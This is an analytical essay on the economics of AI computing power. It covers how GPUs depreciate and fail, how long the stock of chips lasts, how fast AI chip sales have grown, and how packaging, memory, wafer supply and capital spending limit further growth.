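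Accounting life matters to investors because it affects reported profit. If a company buys a chip for $30,000 and spreads the cost evenly over six years, it records an expense of $5,000 a year. If it spreads the cost over three years, the expense is $10,000 a year. The company pays the same amount for the same chip either way, and it can keep using the chip after the accounting life ends.

Starting in January 2025, Meta lengthened the accounting life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened that of some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating their profits by depreciating equipment over too many years. CNN reported that uncertainty about how long chips remain useful has added to fears of an AI bubble.

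Burry's argument concerns when chips stop earning enough to justify their price, not when owners switch them off. A company might have to write down the value of its chips and still run them, because the purchase price is already spent and only the running costs matter to that decision. The dispute therefore has little bearing on the present stock. It could affect future additions, since disappointed investors would probably finance fewer purchases.

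"Depreciation" can mean an expense in a company's accounts, a fall in a chip's resale price or a loss of working chips. Epoch AI assumes in its Nvidia estimate that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, which roughly matches reports that A100s and H100s sold for half their original price after two years. Economists also use a 30% depreciation rate for the stock of computing power itself, but that rate comes from a different source.

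### The Titan supercomputer and the rate of 0.3

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, assumes that the stock of computing power depreciates at a continuous rate of 0.3 a year, which removes 26% of the stock over a full year. Epoch AI based this rate on the 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in the Titan supercomputer, which it says lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Dividing 1 by 2.8 gives 0.36, which Epoch AI gives as approximately 0.3.

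On a machine of Titan's size, a failure rate of 0.3 a year would mean about 15 failures a day. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, describe much lower rates for most of its life:

| Period | GPUs | Failures | Failures per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to mid-2015 | 18,688 | 1 a week | 0.003 |
| Worst period | 18,688 | 12 a day | 0.23 |
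| After mid-2017, replacement units | 9,500 | 1 a day | 0.04 |
| After mid-2017, older units | 9,188 | 5 a day | 0.20 |

Even in the worst period, Titan's GPUs failed less often than the GATE rate implies. Most of those failures came from a manufacturing defect on the circuit board, not in the GPU chips. According to Wang and colleagues, silver sulphide formed on a resistor and eventually broke the circuit. Heat sped up the damage, so GPUs at the top of a rack failed sooner than those lower down. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 units, choosing those that were most likely to fail according to Nvidia's predictive model. Many of them had probably not failed yet.

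The average of 2.8 years may therefore measure how long units stayed in the machine, whether or not they failed. GATE relies on *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), which analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one GPU in service for one year). *SSH-Net* (2026), a later statistical study of the same records, reports that they cover more than 30,000 GPUs because the laboratory swapped so many. Dividing the GPU-years by the number of GPUs gives roughly 3.3 years per unit, but many of these periods ended when the laboratory removed a working GPU or closed the machine.

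*SSH-Net* also reports that 4,220 of the 19,319 GPUs left after data cleaning, or 22%, had suffered a first failure. That would be 0.3 failures per GPU per year only if the GPUs had been in service for an average of nine months. If the average was three years, the rate was about 0.07. Some of those first failures were memory errors, which can also occur in healthy GPUs, so the rate of permanent failure could be lower still.

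The replacement units did better, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the evidence about how long they lasted is limited. Titan closed in August 2019, so units installed in 2017 can have run for at most two years and eight months, although the GATE paper says they often ran for more than three years. The longest-lasting replacements were probably installed in 2016. The replacements' failure rate of about 0.04 a year is better evidence, but it also covers only young units.

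The failures on Titan therefore don't support 0.3 as a rate of physical failure. The rate could still be reasonable for a model that also counts obsolescence, which GATE's main text mentions as a reason for fast depreciation. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026), a study of the carbon footprints of different kinds of processor, uses the same rate for GPUs and attributes it partly to rapid advances in AI hardware. But justifying the rate this way requires evidence of how often owners replace working chips, which failures on Titan can't provide.

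### Newer evidence on failures

Recent studies mostly count interruptions, which are much more common than permanent failures. Meta had 268 GPU-related failures during 54 days of training its large language model Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI calculates from this that each GPU would fail about once in nine years, or 0.11 times a year. Some of those GPUs would have returned to service after a restart or repair, so the average H100 should last longer than nine years if failure is the only cause of retirement and the rate doesn't rise with age.

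Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied errors over 855 days in Delta, an academic system with 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. Most of these errors required resetting the GPU or rebooting its node, the server that contains it. Recovery took 23 hours in one incident, but the average node was available 99.5% of the time, so failures awaiting recovery reduced Delta's working stock by only half a percent on average.

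Failures have a larger effect on jobs that need many GPUs at once. Cui and colleagues estimate that operators would need 5% to 20% more GPUs to keep such jobs running. The spare GPUs work and count toward the world's stock, but much of their capacity goes unused.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites higher failure rates of 2% to 5% a month from an IBM report on the company's AI clusters. If every failure had been permanent, IBM would have lost 22% to 46% of the hardware in a year. But IBM reported that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor, which suggests that much of the equipment returned to service.

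Old chips can be reliable. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year of operating 128 second-hand V100s, a 2017 model. Staff resolved 50 of them by restarting software or rebooting machines. The other eight required new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. One failure among 128 GPUs is a rate of 0.8% a year, although with so few GPUs the true rate could easily be 4%. These GPUs had also survived use by their first owners and passed a selection process, so they were probably more reliable than average for their age.

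The evidence suggests that permanent failures usually remove a few percent of chips a year, and probably less than 10%. At 4% a year, failures would have reduced the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 to about 19.6 million. The main danger is a defect shared by many chips. Titan ran for more than two years with almost no failures before its resistors began to corrode. About two-thirds of the world's AI computing power was less than a year old at the end of 2025, so a good record so far is weak evidence of how those chips will perform at the age of five.

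### What happens when additions level off

When additions stop growing, the stock keeps rising until retirements match them. With a constant retirement rate, this happens when d × S = A, so the stock settles at A ÷ d. With a fixed service life, it settles at A × L. Both results amount to the same rule:

final stock = annual additions × average service life

If additions hold at 13 million H100e a year, the stock eventually settles at 65 million with a service life of five years, or at 43 million with an annual retirement rate of 0.3. At that point, new chips only replace retired ones. With a fixed five-year life, the stock reaches its final level within five years of additions becoming constant, while with a constant retirement rate it approaches that level gradually. At a rate of d = 0.2, the stock is at 60 million after ten years, short of its eventual 65 million.

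Shiller uses this logic in the scenario where neither chip production nor chip technology improves after 2025. Shiller puts the life of a leading GPU at five to eight years and translates that into a simple schedule. All chips work for five years, and then a third of the survivors retire each year. The stock therefore levels off at this multiple of annual production:

5 + 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 5 + 2 = 7

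This is the source of Shiller's statement that the stock could reach about seven times current yearly production. The projection table, however, levels off at 1.03 × 10^23 operations per second, which is 7.9 times the starting figure. The table seems to keep every chip for the year of its production and five more years before retirements begin, which makes the sum 6 + 2 = 8. The 2030 figure is exactly six times the 2025 figure, which fits this explanation.

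The schedule is also slightly more generous than the stated range of five to eight years. In the eighth year, 30% of chips are still working, and chips older than eight years account for about 0.6 of the total of seven. Retiring every chip after eight years would lower the multiple to 6.4. The choice between Shiller's schedule and other assumptions matters much more:

| Assumption | Final stock ÷ annual additions | Final stock (FLOP/s) |
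|---|---|---|
| Retirement rate of 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Service life of 5 years | 5 | 6.5 × 10^22 |
| Shiller's text | 7 | 9.1 × 10^22 |
| Shiller's table | 7.9 | 1.03 × 10^23 |
| Retirement rate of 0.04 | 25 | 3.3 × 10^23 |

The last row assumes that chips leave the stock only when they fail, at the rate of Titan's replacement units. The stock would take decades to reach that level, and nobody knows whether AI chips can last that long. But in Shiller's scenario, chips don't get better or cheaper, so owners lose the main reason to replace ones that still work. They would keep many chips until they broke, and a multiple of seven may be too low. If chips keep improving and power is scarce, owners will replace them sooner, and a service life of about five years is easier to defend.

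## How fast the market has grown

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI published this estimate in late October 2026, and Nvidia's results three weeks later give little reason to think growth has slowed since then. Other measures of the market have grown at very different rates. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold slightly fewer AI chips than a year earlier, but customers spent about 50% more on them and got almost three times as much computing power.

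| Nvidia's AI chips | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.07 million | 1.03 million | 0.97 |
| Spending, in 2025 dollars | $26.4 billion | $40.0 billion | 1.52 |
| Computing power sold | 0.83 million H100e | 2.37 million H100e | 2.85 |
| Computing power sold since 2022 | 3.5 million H100e | 10.7 million H100e | 3.1 |

The spending figures come from Epoch AI's analysis of price and performance, and the rest from the January 2026 table of chip production. Two simple identities connect the first three rows:

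growth in computing power sold = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

growth in computing power sold = growth in chips sold × growth in computing power per chip

Nvidia's figure of 2.85 for this period equals both 1.52 × 1.88 and 0.97 × 2.94. The stock, in the last row, grew fastest because it was still small compared with a year's sales. In the twelve months to September 2025, Nvidia sold 7.2 million H100e, about twice as much as it had sold from 2022 up to the start of those twelve months.

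### Revenue

Revenue is the best-documented measure of growth. Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023. It grew 3.4-fold to $38.9 billion the next year, then 2.6-fold to $102.2 billion the year after.

Growth in spending on AI chips has slowed since 2023, but annual totals are slow to show the change. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips from all designers quadrupled within 2023, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter to $15.5 billion in the last, in 2025 dollars. Spending in 2024 as a whole was 3.1 times the 2023 total, largely because spending in the early quarters of 2023 was so low. In the last quarter of 2024, spending was 2.5 times its level a year earlier, and in the last quarter of 2025 it was 1.6 times. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Nvidia's AI sales had followed the same pattern, rising more than fourfold in 2023 and then growing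 by about 70% a year.

Revenue growth has since sped up again. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. That is more than Nvidia's computing revenue for the whole year to January 2025, although the quarterly figure also includes networking.

Most of the acceleration came from outside the largest cloud companies. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which summarises Nvidia's filing, those companies bought $60.1 billion of data-centre products. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, 195% more than a year earlier. These figures imply that sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 71%, in line with the 70% growth that Epoch AI had expected in their capital spending in 2026.

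### Computing power per dollar

Computing power has grown faster than revenue because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It divided the total performance of all AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, so a chip that few people bought has little effect on the result.

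That rate is an average over two very different periods. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, while buyers mostly chose the same chip, the H100. It then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Blackwell chips. The estimate also depends somewhat on the method. Epoch AI fitted a trend through all twelve quarters, but comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

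Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in performance per dollar gives the growth in computing power sold:

| Year | Spending, in 2025 dollars | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1 | 1.23 | 3.8 |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6 | 1.91 | 3.1 |

Almost all of the growth in 2024 came from higher spending, but in 2025 better chips contributed more than the increase in spending did. Part of the 2024 jump reflects wider coverage, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin that year. Leaving them out lowers the growth in spending from a factor of 3.1 to about 2.7.

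The growth in the last column for 2025 is higher than in Epoch AI's other estimates because it is based on total processing performance (speed times number of bits, as in Dean's estimate), which counts the B300's fast 4-bit arithmetic. At the price and performance that Epoch AI lists, a B300 equals about 3.9 H100s on this measure, compared with 2.53 in the sales database. Using the B300's 8-bit rating instead lowers the 2025 gain in performance per dollar from 91% to about 67%, and the growth in computing power sold from 3.1-fold to 2.7-fold. The lower growth figure matches Epoch AI's separate estimate in May 2026 that additions grew 2.7-fold in 2025, though the rounded sales totals give a factor of about 2.5. Combining the 49% rate with a stock counted in 8-bit H100e could therefore mislead a forecaster.

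Average performance per dollar can also rise when buyers switch to another designer's chips, even if no chip gets better or cheaper. Google's TPU v6e provides almost six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. In the third quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e accounted for about 6% of spending and 15% of the performance bought. But much of its advantage comes from how Epoch AI defines price. Epoch AI uses what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs, but what customers pay Nvidia for its chips, which includes Nvidia's much larger profit margin. If Google sells more TPUs to outside customers, as it has begun to do, those buyers will probably pay more than Google does, and the measured advantage will shrink.

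Over longer periods, performance per dollar has risen by an estimated 30% to 50% a year. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300, the version of the B300 sold in large rack systems, costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times as high, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI also found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their cost doubled every 13. Performance therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so performance per dollar rose by about 33% a year. This rate may be lower because supercomputers include networking and other equipment that improved more slowly than the chips.

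### Chips sold and computing power per chip

The number of chips and the power of each chip have taken turns driving growth. These figures for Nvidia, added up from Epoch AI's January table, compare the third quarter of each year:

| Third quarter of | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e sold | Growth in H100e sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.22 million | 0.33 | 0.07 million | |
| 2023 | 0.40 million | 0.86 | 0.34 million | 4.6 |
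| 2024 | 1.07 million | 0.78 | 0.83 million | 2.4 |
| 2025 | 1.03 million | 2.30 | 2.37 million | 2.9 |

In the year to the third quarter of 2023, Nvidia sold almost twice as many chips, and the average chip became two and a half times as powerful as the H100 replaced the A100. The next year's growth came entirely from selling more chips. The average chip became slightly less powerful because Nvidia was selling large numbers of H20s to China. After Blackwell arrived, the total computing power sold nearly tripled, although the number of chips sold fell by 3%.

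Nvidia sold fewer chips in 2025 only if each Blackwell is counted as one chip. Each Blackwell contains two dies, so the number of dies sold rose by a factor of 1.8, and computing power per die rose by a factor of about 1.6. Dies are the better measure for projecting growth from the output of chip factories, because the factories had to make more of them even though sales of finished chips fell.

Google's TPUs went through a similar change in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100e. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 21% in three months. The second quarter was a low starting point, so shipments may not keep doubling every quarter, which would mean 16-fold growth in a year. The estimates imply that Broadcom shipped about 485,000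 TPUs in the second quarter of 2026, fewer than the roughly 690,000 that the January table lists for the same quarter of 2025.

A comparison with the same quarter of the previous year is more informative. The January table shows about 780,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, with a combined computing power of 0.80 million H100e. A year later the number of chips was about 800,000, almost the same, but their computing power was 2.5 times as high. Unless later revisions have changed the 2025 figures much, the computing power of TPU shipments has been growing at about the same rate as that of the whole market.

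Broadcom's AI chip revenue suggests somewhat faster growth. It was $16.7 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended in early August 2026, 3.2 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. But this revenue includes networking chips and accelerators for customers other than Google. It should also have grown faster than computing power because Google pays more per H100e for its newer chips, about $5,150 on the TPU v7 compared with $4,400 on the v6e at Epoch AI's estimated prices.

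### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published at least five growth rates for AI computing power. They mostly differ because they describe different quantities or different years:

| Growth factor per year | Period | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 2019 to 2024 | Stock of Nvidia chips, after subtracting failures |
| 3.3 | 2022 to 2025 | Quarterly sales by all major designers |
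| About 6 | 2023 | Quarterly sales by all major designers |
| 2.5 | 2024 to 2026 | Quarterly sales by all major designers |
| About 3 | 2025 | Stock of all designers' chips |

The oldest of these estimates, which Shiller cites, is the 2.3-fold growth in the stock of Nvidia computing power. Epoch AI started from a list of known data centres and estimated how much their owners had spent on each model of Nvidia chip. The list covered about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI scaled the spending up to match the total, assuming that the missing data centres had bought the same mix of chips. It then converted spending into 16-bit operations per second, subtracted chips that had probably failed, and fitted an exponential trend to the running total. Repeating the calculation with random samples of the data centres gave a 90% confidence interval of 2.2 to 2.5.

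The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The underlying totals grew by a factor of only 1.7 in 2023, the slowest growth of any year in the period, but the sales data show the fastest growth in that year. This is most likely because the newest chips were slow to appear in the list of known data centres. At the end of 2023, the estimate included Hopper chips with the computing power of about 0.46 million H100s. The January sales table shows that about a million Hoppers had been sold by then. Even if chips took three months to start operating, about 0.6 million would have been in use. Random resampling can't reveal this error, because every sample comes from the same list. The growth rate over the whole period may still be about right, since most of the missing Hoppers would have appeared in the list by the end of 2024.

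The factor of 3.3 describes sales in each quarter. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the H100e sold, which is the standard way to estimate a constant growth rate:

ln(H100e sold in a quarter) = *a* + *b* × time in years

The growth factor is then *e*^*b*, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 4.1. Over five years, sales would grow 143-fold at the low end and nearly 1,160-fold at the high end.

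Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the factor of 3.3 as the growth of "global AI compute capacity" and gives a total of 17.1 million H100e in the same sentence. In Epoch AI's data, the total stock grew more than fourfold in 2024 and slightly less than threefold in 2025, not 3.3-fold each year as a reader would naturally conclude from that sentence.

The 2023 surge raises every average that includes it. Epoch AI attributes the surge to the rush to train and run AI models after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, which Nvidia met with its new H100. Suppose that quarterly sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two. The average growth factor is:

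(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) = 3.3

After the first year, growth never came close to that rate. The average also keeps falling as more years follow the initial surge. Two more years of 2.5-fold growth would bring it to 3.0, and someone comparing the two averages might wrongly conclude that growth had slowed.

The surge raises the average in the Nvidia figures too. From the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, the computing power Nvidia sold grew by an average factor of 3.2 a year. Starting one year later lowers the average to 2.6. Over five years, growth by a factor of 3.3 a year gives a projection four times as large as growth by a factor of 2.5. The lower rate is the better starting point, because nothing since 2023 has resembled the first rush for H100s.

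The growth of the leading AI companies is another poor guide to how fast the whole market is growing. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Both companies started small and can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies together use 20% of the world's AI computing power. If the amount they use quadrupled every year while the world total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that, they couldn't grow much faster than the world total.

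### Is growth still slowing?

The slowdown after 2023 is clear, but the evidence of any further slowing is weak. Epoch AI found some signs of it in the quarterly data since 2024, but they were not statistically significant, and it suggested they might instead reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but its accounts up to July 2026 included no Rubin revenue.

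The lull is a plausible explanation, given what happened around Blackwell's release. Computing power per dollar hardly improved in the year before Blackwell arrived, then rose rapidly. The total computing power Nvidia sold grew 2.4-fold in that year and 2.9-fold in the year after. A trend fitted to data that end just before a new generation of chips will tend to understate long-run growth.

Rubin's first revenue was $20 billion in the quarter to October, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If Rubin provided twice as much computing power per dollar as the chips it replaced, Nvidia would have sold nearly a fifth more computing power for the same money. Blackwell brought in about $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, so Rubin's launch has been larger in dollars,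 but it is a smaller share of a much larger business.

Li's finding that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year also fits steady growth. The growth of the stock depends on the size of the new additions compared with the stock that already exists:

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (next year's additions ÷ current stock)

If additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, from 13 million H100e to 32.5 million, the stock of 20 million will grow by a factor of 1 + 32.5 ÷ 20 = 2.6. The stock tripled in 2025, but its growth would slow to this rate even if sales kept growing as fast as before. It had grown unusually fast because the surge in sales began when few chips existed. If sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the stock's annual growth factor will gradually fall towards 2.5.

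Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter is better evidence of a slowdown. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion, 12% more than in the quarter to October. But secwatch.observer notes that the next quarter includes an extra week. Revenue of $130 billion over fourteen weeks is $9.3 billion a week, only about 4% more than the $8.9 billion a week in the latest quarter. At that pace, weekly revenue would grow 18% in a year, while revenue grew 20% in the latest quarter alone.

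One quarterly forecast is weak evidence. Companies have good reason to forecast less than they expect to deliver, and Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China. Nvidia also expects much faster growth over the following year. The evidence as a whole suggests that the computing power sold each quarter was still growing close to 2.5-fold a year in late 2026, though the data are too noisy to rule out twofold or threefold growth.

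### Forecasts and what followed

At least one prominent market forecast proved far too low within about a year. In August 2025 the market research firm Omdia forecast that AI chip sales would reach $286 billion in 2030. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was already equivalent to $430 billion a year.

Omdia's forecast covers only chips, from all designers, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment, complete servers and software. Networking made up 18% of that revenue when Epoch AI estimated Blackwell prices. Subtracting that share leaves about $350 billion a year, and subtracting a tenth of the remainder for other server parts leaves about $320 billion. Nvidia's chip sales would fall below Omdia's $286 billion only if everything else made up more than a third of its data-centre revenue. Adding chip sales by Google, AMD, Amazon and the Chinese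 designers would widen the gap between the forecast and actual sales.

Omdia's forecast was cautious compared with the world's spending on AI chips in 2025, which Epoch AI's figures put at about $196 billion. If Omdia was measuring roughly the same thing, sales would have had to grow by only 8% a year to reach $286 billion in 2030, whereas spending grew by more than 60% in 2025. The forecast could still prove right, but only if sales fell well below their present level by 2030.

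A market forecast in dollars can also understate growth in computing power, because performance per dollar improves. If spending grew by only 8% a year and performance per dollar improved by 30% to 50% a year, the computing power sold would grow by 40% to 62% a year. After five years, annual sales would be about 47% higher in dollars, but between five and eleven times as high in computing power.

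Forecasts from people closer to the chip supply have been more accurate so far, though over much shorter periods. Dean's forecast that the world would add 11 million H100e in 2025 was about 15% too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow by a factor of 2 to 3 that year, based on spending growth of about 70% and the historical improvement in chips. Li's figure of 2.6 falls within that range, even though Nvidia's revenue grew faster than 70%.

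Nvidia and Broadcom expect rapid growth to continue through 2027. Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Fierce Network reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the company's AI business might double in 2027. Both rates are lower than the companies' recent growth but far above what Omdia's forecast implied.

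If Nvidia's revenue grows 75% and computing power per dollar improves by 30% to 50% a year, the computing power it sells will grow by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6. The lower end may be more realistic. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for that year, and if prices rise, part of the extra revenue will come from charging more for the same chips.

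## What limits the growth of chip supply

Chip factories could probably support growth of about 2.5× a year through 2027, but sustaining that rate until 2030 would be much harder. The large cloud companies would have to spend $6 trillion to $11 trillion in 2030 alone, compared with about $0.8 trillion in 2026, and the world's AI chips would need more than 500 gigawatts of power. Packaging ran short first, then memory. Funding tightened in 2026, and logic factories and electricity could be the next constraints.

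### Packaging and memory

An accelerator needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, as well as high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic output. It divided the amount of each component the companies' chips needed by the supply available when those chips were being made. A logic die leaves the factory about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about 8 weeks before.

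According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) had effectively sold out by May 2026, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. This is better evidence of scarcity than a 90% share. Few companies outside AI buy HBM or this kind of packaging, so AI companies would use most of the supply even in a glut.

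Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. It eased because TSMC expanded quickly:

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 (reported plan) |

The 2027 figure is industry talk reported in Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. TSMC would have to increase output about 1.7× a year from the end of 2025 to reach it by the end of 2027, or 2.0× a year to reach it by mid-2027. The computing power on each wafer also rises. If computing power per unit of chip area improves 1.35× a year, as Dean assumes, packaging could support growth in total computing power of 2.3× to 2.7× a year. Growth could be slower if larger and more complicated packages are defective more often. Equipment could also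 arrive late. Chen reports that delivery takes at least seven to nine months and that TSMC had not yet divided its orders among suppliers in July 2026.

Memory became the tighter limit during 2025. Micron estimated that the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) nearly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. American designers also gained access to memory that had previously gone to China, but this was a one-time gain. Samsung alone shipped about $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before new US export controls closed off most of that market.

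Newer chips need slightly less memory for each unit of computing power. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, or 141 per H100e, while the newer B300 has 288, or 114 per H100e. Even if designers made the same saving every year, HBM output would have to double annually for computing power to grow 2.5× a year. When Dean made the forecast in April 2025, SK Hynix was projecting that demand would grow only 1.6× a year.

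Memory makers can shift some production from ordinary memory to HBM, because HBM consists of stacked memory chips of the same basic kind. Makers of phones, cars and games consoles then have to compete for the remaining ordinary memory, and according to Epoch AI, AI demand raised memory prices across those industries in 2025. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the HBM shortage would probably last through 2027. In the autumn, Intel still said that shortages of packaging and memory were limiting its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

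### How long logic capacity can last

Logic manufacturing has been less of a limit because the same factories also make processors for phones, computers and networking equipment. AI companies used about 400,000 advanced wafers for their 2025 chips, out of roughly 3.3 million produced. They can get more by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new factory.

How long this can continue depends on how quickly AI's share rises. If computing power sold grows 2.5× a year and each wafer provides 1.35 times as much computing power as the year before, AI companies need 2.5 ÷ 1.35 = 1.85 times as many wafers each year. Their share of output then changes as follows:

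next year's share = this year's share × 1.85 ÷ growth factor of total wafer output

Dean assumed that total output would grow about 15% a year. The second column uses 30%, as an illustration of a faster expansion.

| Year | AI share if output grows 15% a year | AI share if output grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 19% | 17% |
| 2027 | 31% | 24% |
| 2028 | 50% | 35% |
| 2029 | 81% | 49% |
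| 2030 | Over 100% | 70% |

Once AI companies can't take any more wafers from other buyers, their wafer supply can grow only as fast as factory capacity. Growth in computing power would then fall from 2.5× a year to between 1.55× (1.15 × 1.35) and 1.75× (1.30 × 1.35). Dean expected this slowdown soon after 2027, with the number of chips growing only about 1.25× a year.

Supply would tighten well before AI's share reached 100%, because phone makers would pay more before giving up their last wafers. AI data centres also need other chips that compete with accelerators for the same wafers. TSMC says that demand is rising for networking chips and for the ordinary processors that AI agents use. The supply of suitable wafers is smaller still when chip designers all move to the same generation of manufacturing process. Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which brought in 33% of the company's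 wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

TSMC's plans suggest that output will grow faster than Dean assumed. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, the company told investors in October 2026 that it had nearly 20 factories under construction. It expects:

- annual capacity for its newest process, 2-nanometre, to more than double in 2027
- a new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, to start production in the first half of 2027, and another in the first half of 2028
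- its second Arizona factory to start 3-nanometre production in the third quarter of 2027
- its second factory in Japan to follow in 2028.

TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, so expanding 3-nanometre production this late is unusual. It is also converting older 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production, but this adds less to total capacity than a new factory would because it reduces 5-nanometre capacity.

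TSMC still seems to expect growth somewhat below 2.5× a year. MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records its January forecast that AI accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage a year from 2024 to 2029. If revenue grew 57% a year, computing power per wafer improved 1.35× a year and wafer prices stayed the same, the computing power TSMC supplied would grow about 2.1× a year. Business has since been better than TSMC expected. In January it forecast sales growth of about 30% for 2026, but in October it raised the forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). By then its investment budget had risen to $60 billion to $64 billion, from $52 billion to $56 billion in January.

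### Capital spending overtakes cash flow

Large cloud companies paid for most of their early AI data centres with cash from their existing businesses. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before investment. Since the second quarter of 2023, capital spending had grown about 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would equal operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

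The forecast proved accurate. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion from operations. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (中财网, 2026) reports that four large cloud companies spent about $25 billion more than they generated in the third quarter alone. Their capital spending had risen 108% in a year, faster than Epoch AI's trend, and their operating cash flow had risen 10%, slower than the trend. Both differences bring forward the date when capital spending exceeds operating cash flow.

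Some companies' spending overtook their cash flow much earlier than their own trends implied. Epoch AI extrapolated that this would happen at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. It happened at Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft's cash flow in the third quarter was $58 billion, still above its spending of $39.4 billion, but the company expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter.

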